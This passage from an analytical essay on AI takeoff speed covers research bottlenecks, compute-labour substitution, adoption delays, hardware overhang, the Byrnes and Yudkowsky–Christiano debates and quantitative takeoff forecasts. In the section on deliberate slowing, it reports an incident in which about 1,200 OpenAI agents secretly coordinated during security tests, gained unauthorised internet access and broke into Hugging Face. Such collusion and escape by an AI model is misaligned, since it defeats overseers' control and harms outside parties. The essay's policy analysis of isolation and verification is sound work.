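Physical experiments are harder to avoid. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a series of tests. A researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction *r* would lead to progress. With probability β the researcher picks the best one, and otherwise picks at random. Each test therefore leads to progress with probability

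β + (1 − β)*r*.

A more intelligent researcher has a higher β, but each test takes the same time whoever chose it.

Suppose *r* is 0.1, and β is 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. The ordinary researcher needs 5.3 tests on average for each success, and the superintelligent one needs 1.1. If a test takes a month, superintelligence makes research nearly five times as fast, but each success still takes over a month on average. The advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, up to a limit of 0.9/0.1, or nine. It almost disappears when most hypotheses are good, because random choices then usually work.

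The model also includes chokepoints, where somebody has to approve a step. If every success in the example also required six months for approval, the ordinary researcher would need 11.3 months and the superintelligent one 7.1. The superintelligent researcher's advantage would fall from nearly five times to 1.6 times, because approval takes the same time for both. In Luuk's simulation of a digital field, chokepoints reduced the advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

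The model assumes, but does not show, that a test takes the same time however intelligent the researcher is. A more intelligent researcher might design a shorter experiment, settle several hypotheses at once or run many tests in parallel. The ninefold limit on the speedup also depends on setting β at 0.1 for the ordinary researcher, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. In another of Luuk's simulations, the superintelligent researcher was up to 55 times as fast as one with a β of 0.009.

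Luuk accepts that purely digital fields can be an exception, because their tests may run at computer speed. Much of AI research is digital, so the argument applies less to improving software than to the later stages of a takeoff, when AI is used to develop drugs, materials or robots. An organisation with human researchers would face the same delays in these fields, and better methods would help it mainly by reducing wasted tests.

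### Labour and computing power

AI experiments are digital, but they need computing power. If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers and no extra chips, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested. How much this slows takeoff depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments.

Economists often describe this kind of limited substitution with the formula

*Y* = [α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ).

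In AI research, the terms have the following meanings:

- *Y* is the pace of software progress, with today's pace set to 1.
- *K* is the computing power available for research.
- *L* is research labour, whether people or AI supply it.
- α is the weight of computing power, between 0 and 1.
- ρ sets how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. At 1 they are perfect substitutes. At 0 the formula becomes *K*^α · *L*^(1−α), and unlimited labour still brings unlimited progress. Below 0, a fixed amount of either one puts a ceiling on progress.

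Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives both inputs equal weight, so that α is 0.5, and holds *K* at 1. If ρ is −1, the formula simplifies to

*Y* = 2*L* / (*L* + 1),

which stays below 2 however large *L* becomes. Unlimited labour can at most double the pace. If ρ is −0.25,

*Y* = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5*L*^(−0.25))^4.

As *L* grows, the term with *L* approaches zero, and *Y* approaches 1/0.5^4, or 16. In general, the ceiling with equal weights is 2^(−1/ρ).

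| Research labour, compared with today | Pace if ρ = −1 | Pace if ρ = −0.25 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit |

Work that would take people three to twenty years would still take 18 months to ten years at twice the pace. At 16 times the pace, it would take about two to 15 months. But when ρ is −0.25, a thousand times as much labour gets only about halfway to that 16-fold ceiling.

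The equal weights are an assumption too. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the ceilings fall to 1.5 and about 5. If its weight is one third, they rise to 3 and 81. A forecast that relies on the formula therefore needs good estimates of both α and ρ.

These ceilings also apply only while *K* stays fixed. Doubling the computing power doubles the ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. If the computing power for research grew as quickly, so would the ceiling, though the problems would also be getting harder. So a takeoff that reaches this limit doesn't have to stop, but its pace would depend on how fast people and machines can build chips, power stations and data centres.

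### What the exponent might be

Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these imply ceilings from less than twofold to about a hundredfold. Epoch AI used a figure for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about sixfold.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect a weaker limit in AI research. The industrial studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of two, whereas a takeoff could change it by a factor of thousands or more. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers of similar ability. AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous, and could design better experiments or abandon bad ones early. As algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments at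 a given level of capability.

On this basis, Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would allow the pace to rise at least thirtyfold. It gives a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training computation 100,000-fold within a year. The objections to using factory data are strong, but they don't establish the value of ρ in AI research. Forethought chose its range partly because it judged, after talking with AI researchers, that a ceiling below a tenfold increase in pace is implausible.

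Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the substitution between computing power and staff directly. They compiled 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024, and examined how the ratio of the two inputs changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is related to the exponent by ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If σ is above 1, the inputs can replace each other fairly easily, and if it is below 1, a shortage of either input limits what the other can contribute.

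Their basic model gives σ = 2.58, which makes ρ about 0.6 and means there is no ceiling. Their alternative model gives σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, laboratories need labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing unless the laboratory can also run more experiments.

The two models give different results because they count different things. The basic model counts raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Laboratories responded by spending a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if computing power can replace labour. The alternative model counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. By this measure, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on something that was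 becoming more expensive relative to wages, which suggests they could not do without it.

Which model is right depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in large systems. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. Forethought adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the decade before its note, because training runs grew faster than the supply of computing power. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it apparently did not. That is a good argument against fixed proportions, though laboratories were also adding staff, which could have hidden some of the slowdown.

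The data are too limited to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing between research and training, and applied the same ratio to every company and year. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Training computation also appears on both sides of the alternative equation, so that estimate depends mostly on how staff numbers varied with prices. The headcounts include people who do no research, and some of the wages come from job postings.

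Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest a cheaper version of the experiment that Ho and Whitfill proposed, with the random computing budgets given to AI agents instead of people. An even cheaper option is for laboratories to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be subjective, but more directly relevant than the elasticity of a factory.

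### Improvements that run out

Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be of use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*,

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* any further does nothing until *T* grows. AI researchers could then make brilliant discoveries that their laboratory had no means of using. Past progress in algorithms has in fact helped large systems more than small ones. But this may be because laboratories expected ever larger computers and looked for algorithms to suit them. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for other kinds.

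AI may also be better at improving some parts of a system than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The total cost falls to 50.5% of what it was, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the unimproved part accounts for most of the cost. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a piece of software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency.

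A shortage of data could also slow takeoff. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's pace of AI progress after 2028. Developers have partly replaced internet data in mathematics and programming, where a model can generate its own attempts and learn from automatic checks. AI research also offers many quick checks of this kind. In biology, a model may have to wait for slower and more expensive experiments, so a data shortage could slow some abilities much more than others.

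### Adoption

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) argues that AI will improve but that even very capable AI would change the economy slowly. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, he points out, the number of new medicines would still depend on how quickly the American drug regulator could approve them. Energy shortages and workers who hate AI could hold back other industries.

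Much of the economy, including government and the industries it subsidises, is also inefficient and slow to adopt new technology. Cowen expects these sectors' share of the economy to grow as AI makes other sectors more productive, an effect known as the Baumol-Bowen cost disease. Large gains in the more productive sectors then add less and less to total growth, because those sectors make up a shrinking share of the economy.

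Cowen also uses the O-ring model of production, in which the weakest performer can determine how well the whole team does. A basketball team with one poor defender will concede points even if the others defend well, because opponents can keep attacking through that player. He expects people to become the weakest performers wherever they work with advanced AI. A more intelligent model would then add little, because the people working with it could not use the extra intelligence.

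Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual economic growth. If growth rises from 2% to 2.5%, the economy will be about 16% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise be. Growth of 2.5% is far below the 19% a year that even a slow takeoff requires under Christiano's test. Cowen defends his guess by observing that North American growth has stayed close to 2% through four centuries of technological change. But growth is not always steady. In the longer series that Davidson uses for the world economy, it accelerated for centuries before 1913.

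The weakest-link argument holds only while people remain in the process, as they always do in a human-led effort. Cowen exempts some specialised calculations that a machine can do without working with anyone. If whole companies could run that way, they might outcompete those that kept people in every step, though they would still need customers and regulatory approval.

The essay *AI as Normal Technology* takes a related view, which one of its two authors restated at a machine-learning conference in July 2026 (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He calls AI "normal" but still compares it to the industrial revolution. He expects it to change the economy in four stages: models gain capabilities, companies build products on them, early users adopt these products, and organisations restructure their work. He expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun even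 in software engineering.

His main precedent is the electric factory. Owners at first replaced a central steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. They gained much more after rearranging the factory around an assembly line, which was possible because electricity could bring power to any part of the building. The rearrangement also required different training, hiring practices and labour laws, and the whole change took about 40 years. Cowen also uses electricity as a precedent, but expects AI to spread faster. Software needs no new wiring, and AI could help managers plan the reorganisation, so the 40 years are weak evidence for how long this transition will take.

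According to the keynote, coding and debugging were perhaps a third of software engineering before AI agents arrived. The rest was deciding what to build, delivering it and maintaining it. By Amdahl's law, making coding and debugging instant would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast if the other work took as long as before. Reliability is another obstacle, because it is much safer for a company to hand over a task that an agent always completes than one that it completes 70% of the time, with unpredictable failures. Over about two years of model releases, the accuracy of AI agents rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

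### Delays that reach the laboratory

Most of these obstacles lie between a finished AI system and its users. A hospital may be slow to buy a new model, but the AI company can use it for research the day it is finished. The keynote's framework includes an explicit exception for recursive self-improvement or any other discontinuity that makes future effects unlike past ones. Its speaker doubts that success in the laboratory would lead automatically to superintelligence, because AI is still much better at tasks with checkable answers and because some limits are external, such as the 10 to 15 years of clinical trials often needed to develop a medical treatment.

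One can therefore accept his account of the economy and still expect a fast takeoff in capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI might rapidly get better at improving algorithms, which is all the research loop needs, while progressing slowly in the broader abilities that raise economic output. Chan and colleagues similarly allow that AI could be superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before it is superhuman in general.

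Slow adoption can still hold back research, because a company with fewer customers earns less and may be able to buy fewer chips. This effect is weak at present, since investors fund much of the laboratories' spending. If investors lost confidence in future sales, however, the laboratories would run short of money long before AI had transformed the economy.

Local politics can limit the supply of computing power more directly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion. These cancellations would matter little if a takeoff needed only better software, but they would lower the ceiling on research itself if ρ is well below zero.

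### Deliberate slowing

Companies can also slow their own research, and several changed their training plans in 2026 for safety reasons. The delay depends on which activity stops. If a laboratory halts training for six weeks while its researchers continue to design the next system, it loses at most six weeks, and it may lose nothing if the design was not ready anyway. If it instead stops using AI agents for research, work continues at the human pace. If the agents had doubled that pace, six weeks without them would delay research by about three weeks.

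When a company withholds a finished model from the public, customers have to wait and the company forgoes revenue, but its own researchers may still use the model to build the next one. If they do, research continues and outsiders see less of it. A cancelled release is therefore weak evidence that AI capabilities inside the company have stopped improving.

A single pause also adds little to an effort that lasts years; six weeks is about 4% of three years. A continuing limit has a much larger effect. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. If a rule allowed capability to double only once a year, a thousandfold rise would take ten years, however quickly AI could do the research, compared with about five years for the AI researchers in the earlier example with returns to research of 1.2. Such a rule would require an agreed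 measure of capability, and existing benchmarks are poorly suited to this because models can improve on them without becoming generally more able.

Chan and colleagues also propose that governments prepare to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and require some automated research systems to run on isolated networks. They cite an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through a makeshift message board during security tests they were supposed to complete separately. The agents gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Isolation would make such an escape harder, but would probably also slow some ordinary research.

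Competition limits how much one company can slow progress alone. If the leading laboratory is six months ahead and stops for a year, a rival that keeps working will overtake it after six months, so the frontier will stand still for only half the year. A longer delay requires the other leading developers to slow down too, and each needs some way to check that the rest are complying. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways to verify compliance before they need them. They also warn that a government could abuse its power over the pace of research by slowing every company except one that it favours.

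## What could make a takeoff sudden

Takeoff could be sudden, without a long run of AI-led research, if somebody found a single missing insight that made existing parts work together. It could also be sudden if the world already had enough hardware to run many fast copies of a new system as soon as someone discovered how to build it. If both happened, the insight would determine how capable the first system was, and the available hardware would limit how many copies could run in the first week.

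### A missing piece

The usual evidence that a missing piece could make AI suddenly more powerful comes from evolution. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage noting that chimpanzees share 95% of human DNA, yet human intelligence was a sharp break with the past. According to the passage, this lightly suggests that general intelligence resembles "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". The argument does not depend on self-improvement, because humans surpassed every other species without being able to redesign their brains.

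The argument for a sudden takeoff requires that a system be of little use until its last part is in place. In a toy model, a system has five parts, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and its usefulness is the product of the five qualities. With four parts at 0.9 and the fifth missing, usefulness is 0, even though four fifths of the parts are built. Adding the fifth part at 0.9 raises usefulness to 0.9^5, or about 0.59. If usefulness were the average of the five instead, the same addition would raise it only from 0.72 to 0.9.

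So for a takeoff to be sudden, the parts have to be nearly useless without one another, and the last one has to arrive almost complete. If the last part first appears at a quality of 0.1 and improves over several years, usefulness starts at about 0.07 and rises in proportion to that part's quality, which gives people time to notice.

### Spare hardware

A hardware surplus, often called a hardware overhang, exists when the world has far more computing power than a new method needs. The figures in this example are invented:

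- All the AI chips in the world perform 10^22 operations per second.
- The project that discovers the method can use 1% of them, or 10^20 operations per second.
- One copy of the new system, thinking at human speed, needs 10^15 operations per second.

The project can then run 10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000 copies at human speed. If the work divides well among chips, it could instead run 10,000 copies at ten times human speed or 1,000 at a hundred times. Each option supplies the same total amount of thought, but Davidson and Houlden's figures imply that fewer, faster copies help research more than many slower ones.

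| Operations per second for one copy | Copies at human speed | Copies at ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10^15 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10^18 | 100 | 10 |
| 10^20 | 1 | none |

The last row has no surplus, so the project has to wait for better algorithms or more chips. Training time also matters. With the project's chips at full use, training takes under three hours if the system needs 10^24 operations and more than three years if it needs 10^28.

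A hardware surplus also grows while the key insight remains undiscovered. If the stock of AI chips grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 390 times as much hardware will exist after five years. A later discovery could therefore lead to a more sudden takeoff. But most of those chips will already be in use, so the discoverer will have to rent, buy or steal them, which takes time or money.

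### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes combines both routes in *Foom & Doom 1*. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found and that large language models lack.
2. A system with this core needs very little computing power.
3. Once such a system does anything impressive, very little research separates it from superintelligence.
4. So the takeoff is sharp and local: a small group goes from an obscure method to superintelligence while the rest of the world looks much as it does now.

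His evidence for a simple core is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm. The instructions for the whole brain fit in a small genome. With that one design, humans invented farming, science and computers, none of which had shaped the brain's evolution. He also believes that no amount of extra data or training will give language models the same ability, but he doesn't defend this belief. A reader who expects language models to keep improving can accept all his claims about the brain and still reject his conclusion.

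He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed, and even train one from scratch. He expects training to need a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. Ten chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would finish in about 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he has in mind. He also expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of such systems almost as soon as the first one works.

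These guesses rest on disputed views about what the brain computes. One commenter argues that moving data between neurons matters more than arithmetic, and cites an estimate of 5,000 modern chips per brain. The estimate is poor evidence because it came from an AI model and the commenter had not fully checked it. But if it were right, a hundred million chips would run 20,000 copies instead of a hundred million.

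Byrnes estimates that 0 to 30 person-years of research would remain after the first impressive result. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, so they became useful early but may struggle to go beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. He thinks most of the difficulty is in getting such a system to do anything that language models cannot. After that, its developers can enlarge it, speed it up and copy it.

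He expects the transition to take between zero and two years, counting from when the method still seems irrelevant to AGI. At the low end, one training run crosses both thresholds within the same week. He thinks careful developers might lengthen the process by months, but not by years.

### Replies to Byrnes

An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that technologies with great profit potential seldom arrive through one sudden breakthrough, but he lists exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. Suitcases are a weak precedent because there weren't thousands of well-paid engineers looking for a better way to move them. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize. Many able people have tried to prove it, and the proof might still turn out to be short.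 But this example supports the view that a breakthrough could take a long time at least as much as the view that it could come suddenly.

In the most detailed reply under the post, a commenter expects a weak version to come first. It would probably need a very large cluster, and its makers might combine it with language models, so its gains would merge with existing trends. The commenter expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Language models also have a simple core, which the commenter thinks would fit in a 30-page guide, yet they took years of further work. In an answer added in July 2026, Byrnes says that language models needed this long series of improvements because they depend on data and computing power, and that the pattern would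 not carry over to a brain-like system.

Using Go as a rough guide, the same commenter estimates that getting from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one probably takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. That would slow a project already using the largest cluster available, but it would hardly slow one that had succeeded with ten chips, because 3,000 chips are easy to rent. This objection therefore depends on there being no hardware surplus.

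Another commenter argues that because natural selection proceeds by small steps, each innovation in the brain must have been useful when it appeared. If there are 20 of them, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre AGI and need a long time for the rest. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of working machines, but a person who copies a finished one piece by piece may get no motion until the last piece is in place. In the toy model, evolution raised all five qualities together, while a copier sets them one at a time. AI researchers are in a similar position to the copier if they work mainly by copying the brain, but are more likely to go through a series of working machines if they invent their own methods.

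The large investment in AI so far is also evidence for gradual progress. Gradual progress predicts enormous spending before superintelligence, whereas there is no particular reason to expect that spending if a few people with a few chips can build it. The commenter who wrote the detailed reply treats the spending as about two-to-one evidence for gradual progress. Someone who had given a sudden takeoff a 50% chance would lower it to 33%, and someone at 90% would go down to 82%. That seems about right, because Byrnes can say that the money went into language models and has little to do with the method he expects. The commenter gives about a 3% chance to the extreme case, in which a small team with few chips goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. The commenter gives about a 10% chance to a sudden advance that comes before AI can fully automate AI research and is worth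 at least two years of ordinary progress.

### Whether nearly-as-good systems come first

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the same issue in September 2021. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky helped to found, published the exchange that November (MIRI 2021). Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson as the prelude to this exchange. Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

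Christiano's best argument against a sudden takeoff is economic. If it is worth raising some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it, because its owners would have made enormous profits in those six months. Similarly, if a system can improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would have taken off first. He also thinks leading projects rarely find giant gains, because they have already made the easy ones. DeepMind's sudden success at Go came when a large laboratory entered a field of mostly small projects, which could not happen in an industry that had already invested trillions.

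Yudkowsky replies that a precursor can exist without mattering. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but nothing like a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano answers that engineers, unlike evolution, select for usefulness, so they will build useful partial versions. That explains why chimpanzees were useless, but Yudkowsky's point still holds that a modest change to a chimpanzee-like brain opened up a vast range of skills. Nobody can be sure that a profitable partial version exists on the way to every such change.

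His other example, the nuclear pile, is less convincing. Multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to very different outcomes in a pile, but the difference appears quickly only because neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second. If the feedback gain of a research group rose from 0.999 to 1.001, the total improvement after a hundred rounds would be about 105 times the first step instead of 95. With rounds of six months, that difference would take fifty years to appear. A threshold in feedback causes a sudden takeoff only if the rounds are already very short or the gain rises well above 1.

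Christiano thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day change their minds. Such a delay could cause a sudden jump only if the AI kept improving in the meantime. He also says his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

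He complains that Yudkowsky's view allows almost anything to happen before the end. Yudkowsky admitted he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's programming system, stagnated for five years or improved massively in two. This does not make his view false, but it means that smooth progress before the threshold is little evidence against it.

### How often technologies jump

Past technologies can at least show whether sudden jumps are rare. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020, AI Impacts) reports on a search for such jumps in 38 technological trends. A jump counted as large if one event brought more progress than another century of the earlier trend would have, and as robust if it clearly fell outside any plausible extrapolation. Ten events met both criteria, including the development of the first nuclear weapons. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to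 go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength by weight, and the first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

At least one such jump occurred in 32% of the trends, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance of a jump each year. At that rate, any single trend has only about a 2% chance of a large jump in twenty years, but the chance of at least one across fifty independent trends is about 63%. A surprise on at least one measure of AI is therefore quite likely.

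Some of the jumps happened because steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly far enough. In 1919 they made the crossing about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Someone who had tracked speed and range separately might have predicted this. AI could jump in the same way if it were already fast and knowledgeable, and then became able to work reliably for long enough to finish a project.

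Other jumps had little practical value. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Trends in a single product feature, such as size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities, large or small, compared with 0.7 for the other trends in the study.

People suggested many of the trends because they seemed to have jumped, so the 0.1% is probably too high for an ordinary technology. It might be too low for AI. Only two of the trends, chess and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither had a substantial discontinuity. The study also doesn't show whether general intelligence will improve without a large jump, as chess programs did, or with one, as explosives did when physicists found a new source of energy. Byrnes and his critics disagree on this point. A jump often began a period of faster growth. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed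 sharply, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, although Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

### A sudden score and a steady index

Two measures from 2026 seem to support opposite sides. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in its *ARC-AGI-3* paper that the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5% at the release in March. It later reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, on the standard setup it uses to compare companies. Over the same months, the Epoch Capabilities Index showed no break in its trend. Epoch AI reported in September that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra works out at about 16 points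 a year.

Part of the contrast comes from the scale. A score that cannot go below 0% or above 100% tends to change slowly near both ends and quickly in the middle, even if the underlying ability rises steadily. Converting the three scores to odds corrects for this, giving about 1 to 200, 1 to 2.3 and 1.7 to 1. The odds rose about 86-fold in the four months or so to late July and nearly fourfold in the next six weeks, which is roughly a threefold rise per month in both periods. Three scores from different companies' models cannot establish a trend, but they are consistent with a rapid, steady climb. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* points out that continuous progress can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

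The index also combines many benchmarks, so one ability can improve suddenly while the total barely changes. The index would normally gain seven or eight points in about six months, and that gain could come from a large improvement on unfamiliar puzzles and small improvements elsewhere. Grace's finding about product features fits this pattern.

One result does look like a missing piece. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with a different setup that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Changing the software around the same model raised its odds of success from under 2 to 1 to about 1,000 to 1. However, this was a jump on one test, and the index shows no similar jump in general ability.

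These results fit Christiano's expectation of broad and fairly smooth progress better than they fit a world in which AI does little until the end. They are also some evidence against Byrnes's claim that language models lack the ability to work out unfamiliar things for themselves. Solving new puzzles takes some of that ability, though far less than founding and running a company, which is his example. Neither measure can rule out an undiscovered method, because benchmarks measure only existing systems.

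### A long search with a short finish

For a human-led organisation focused on methods, a missing insight would affect when progress comes more than how long the effort takes. Byrnes expects the new method to take 5 to 25 years to arrive, and superintelligence to follow at most two years later. A twelve-year effort could therefore look like a failure for the first eleven years, because nothing impressive would happen until near the end.

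If such an organisation has a 10% chance each year of finding the decisive insight, it has a 27% chance of finding it within three years and an 88% chance within twenty. After nine years without success, the chance for the tenth year is still 10%. A lack of visible progress would therefore not indicate how much time is left, and the organisation would have to do its safety work while its method still looked unpromising.

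How sudden a takeoff is also depends on the kind of insight behind it. People still need training and practice to use a better way of reasoning or choosing experiments, and spare chips cannot run it. If an insight lets machines do the reasoning, they can use surplus hardware immediately, and people would then do little of the inventing. Whether the takeoff stays local depends on secrecy. An idea simple enough to fit in a short guide is easy to leak, and Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world would own enough hardware to use it.

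## Forecasts that put numbers on takeoff

One way to forecast the length of a takeoff is to guess how many years people would need to make the same progress without AI, then divide by the progress multiplier. The multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than with people alone. At a multiplier of 5, ten human-only years of progress take two calendar years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, used this method in a companion to the scenario *AI 2027*. They replaced it with a more complicated model in December 2025, so their figures are now history, but the conversion is easiest to follow there. They supposed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and forecast the time from there to superintelligence, with two milestones in between:

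- A superhuman coder does the programming in AI research as well as a company's best programmer. The company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, and each copy finishes tasks 30 times as fast.
- A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human at all of AI research, including the choice of experiments, with the same speed and numbers.
- A superintelligent AI researcher has a lead over the company's best human researcher that is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one.
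- Artificial superintelligence has a lead of that kind over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

The human-only years come from a thought experiment in which people have just built a system that reaches one milestone but are not allowed to use it in their research on the next. Their staff, hardware and training compute stay fixed.

| Step | Human-only years (80% interval) | Multiplier at the start | Simple division | Median in their simulation |
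|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 | 10 months | 4 months |
| AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 | 9 months | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | under 5 months | 2 months |

The four-year figure in the top row excludes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, in which case the step takes no time.

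Simple division overstates the time because the multiplier rises along the way. On the 19-year step it starts at 25 and ends at 250, so the first human-only year of work takes about two weeks and the last takes a day and a half. Suppose the multiplier grows by the same proportion with each equal portion of the work. If *H* is the number of human-only years, *m* the multiplier at the start and *M* the multiplier at the end, the calendar time is

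(*H*/*m*) × (1 − *m*/*M*) / ln(*M*/*m*).

For 19 years this gives 0.76 × 0.39 ≈ 0.30 years. For 95 years, with the multiplier rising from 250 to 2,000, it gives 0.38 × 0.42 ≈ 0.16 years. Both results match the simulation's medians.

The formula's results vary as widely as its inputs. The step to a superintelligent AI researcher takes 13 days at 2.3 human-only years and about six years at 380. The last step takes a day and a half at the low end of its interval and nearly 1,700 years at the high end, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was probably too high. Their median for the whole takeoff was about one year, but their 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027, three months after the start, to after 2100. Even that interval is too narrow, because the simulation treated the multipliers as known.

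### Where the inputs come from

The 19 years rest on a short calculation about cumulative effort. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that people would need about ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, to build an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and about five more to match the best one. Cumulative effort would then rise from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. A superintelligent researcher is twice as far again on their scale, so effort has to rise by that factor twice more:

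15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 ≈ 19.

If matching the best researcher took ten years instead of five, the factor would be 2 and the next step would take 20 × 2 × 2 − 20 = 60 human-only years. The 80% interval for that five-year guess was 1 to 25 years. Using 1 year in the formula gives 2.3 human-only years for the next step, and using 25 gives about 390. So nearly the whole published interval, from 2.3 to 380 years, comes from uncertainty about that one guess, which the formula greatly magnifies.

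The multiplier of 25 comes from imagining a company whose staff all work 30 times as fast. They would have only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of their own time, and informal polls of researchers suggested that this would limit the gain to a factor of about 7. Having 30 times as many workers might multiply the gain by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best might multiply it by 2.5. After a discount because the AI copies would share blind spots, the product was 26. A second method, based on a survey of five current or former laboratory employees, gave 24. A third multiplied together the gains from each way AI could help and gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside mainly because it felt too high. At a constant multiplier of 417, the 19 years would take under three weeks.

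They also answered the objection, based on Amdahl's law, that slow steps limit the multiplier. If an AI chooses experiments well enough to learn three times as much from each one, research goes three times as fast, even if the experiments take as long as before. That is a good reply if AI becomes much better than people at judging what to try, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did worst at judgement.

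Human-only years also become hard to interpret at high levels of capability. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI may eventually make discoveries that people alone would never make. The human-only time and the multiplier would then both be infinite, so dividing one by the other would give no forecast.

### Nineteen years and three to twenty

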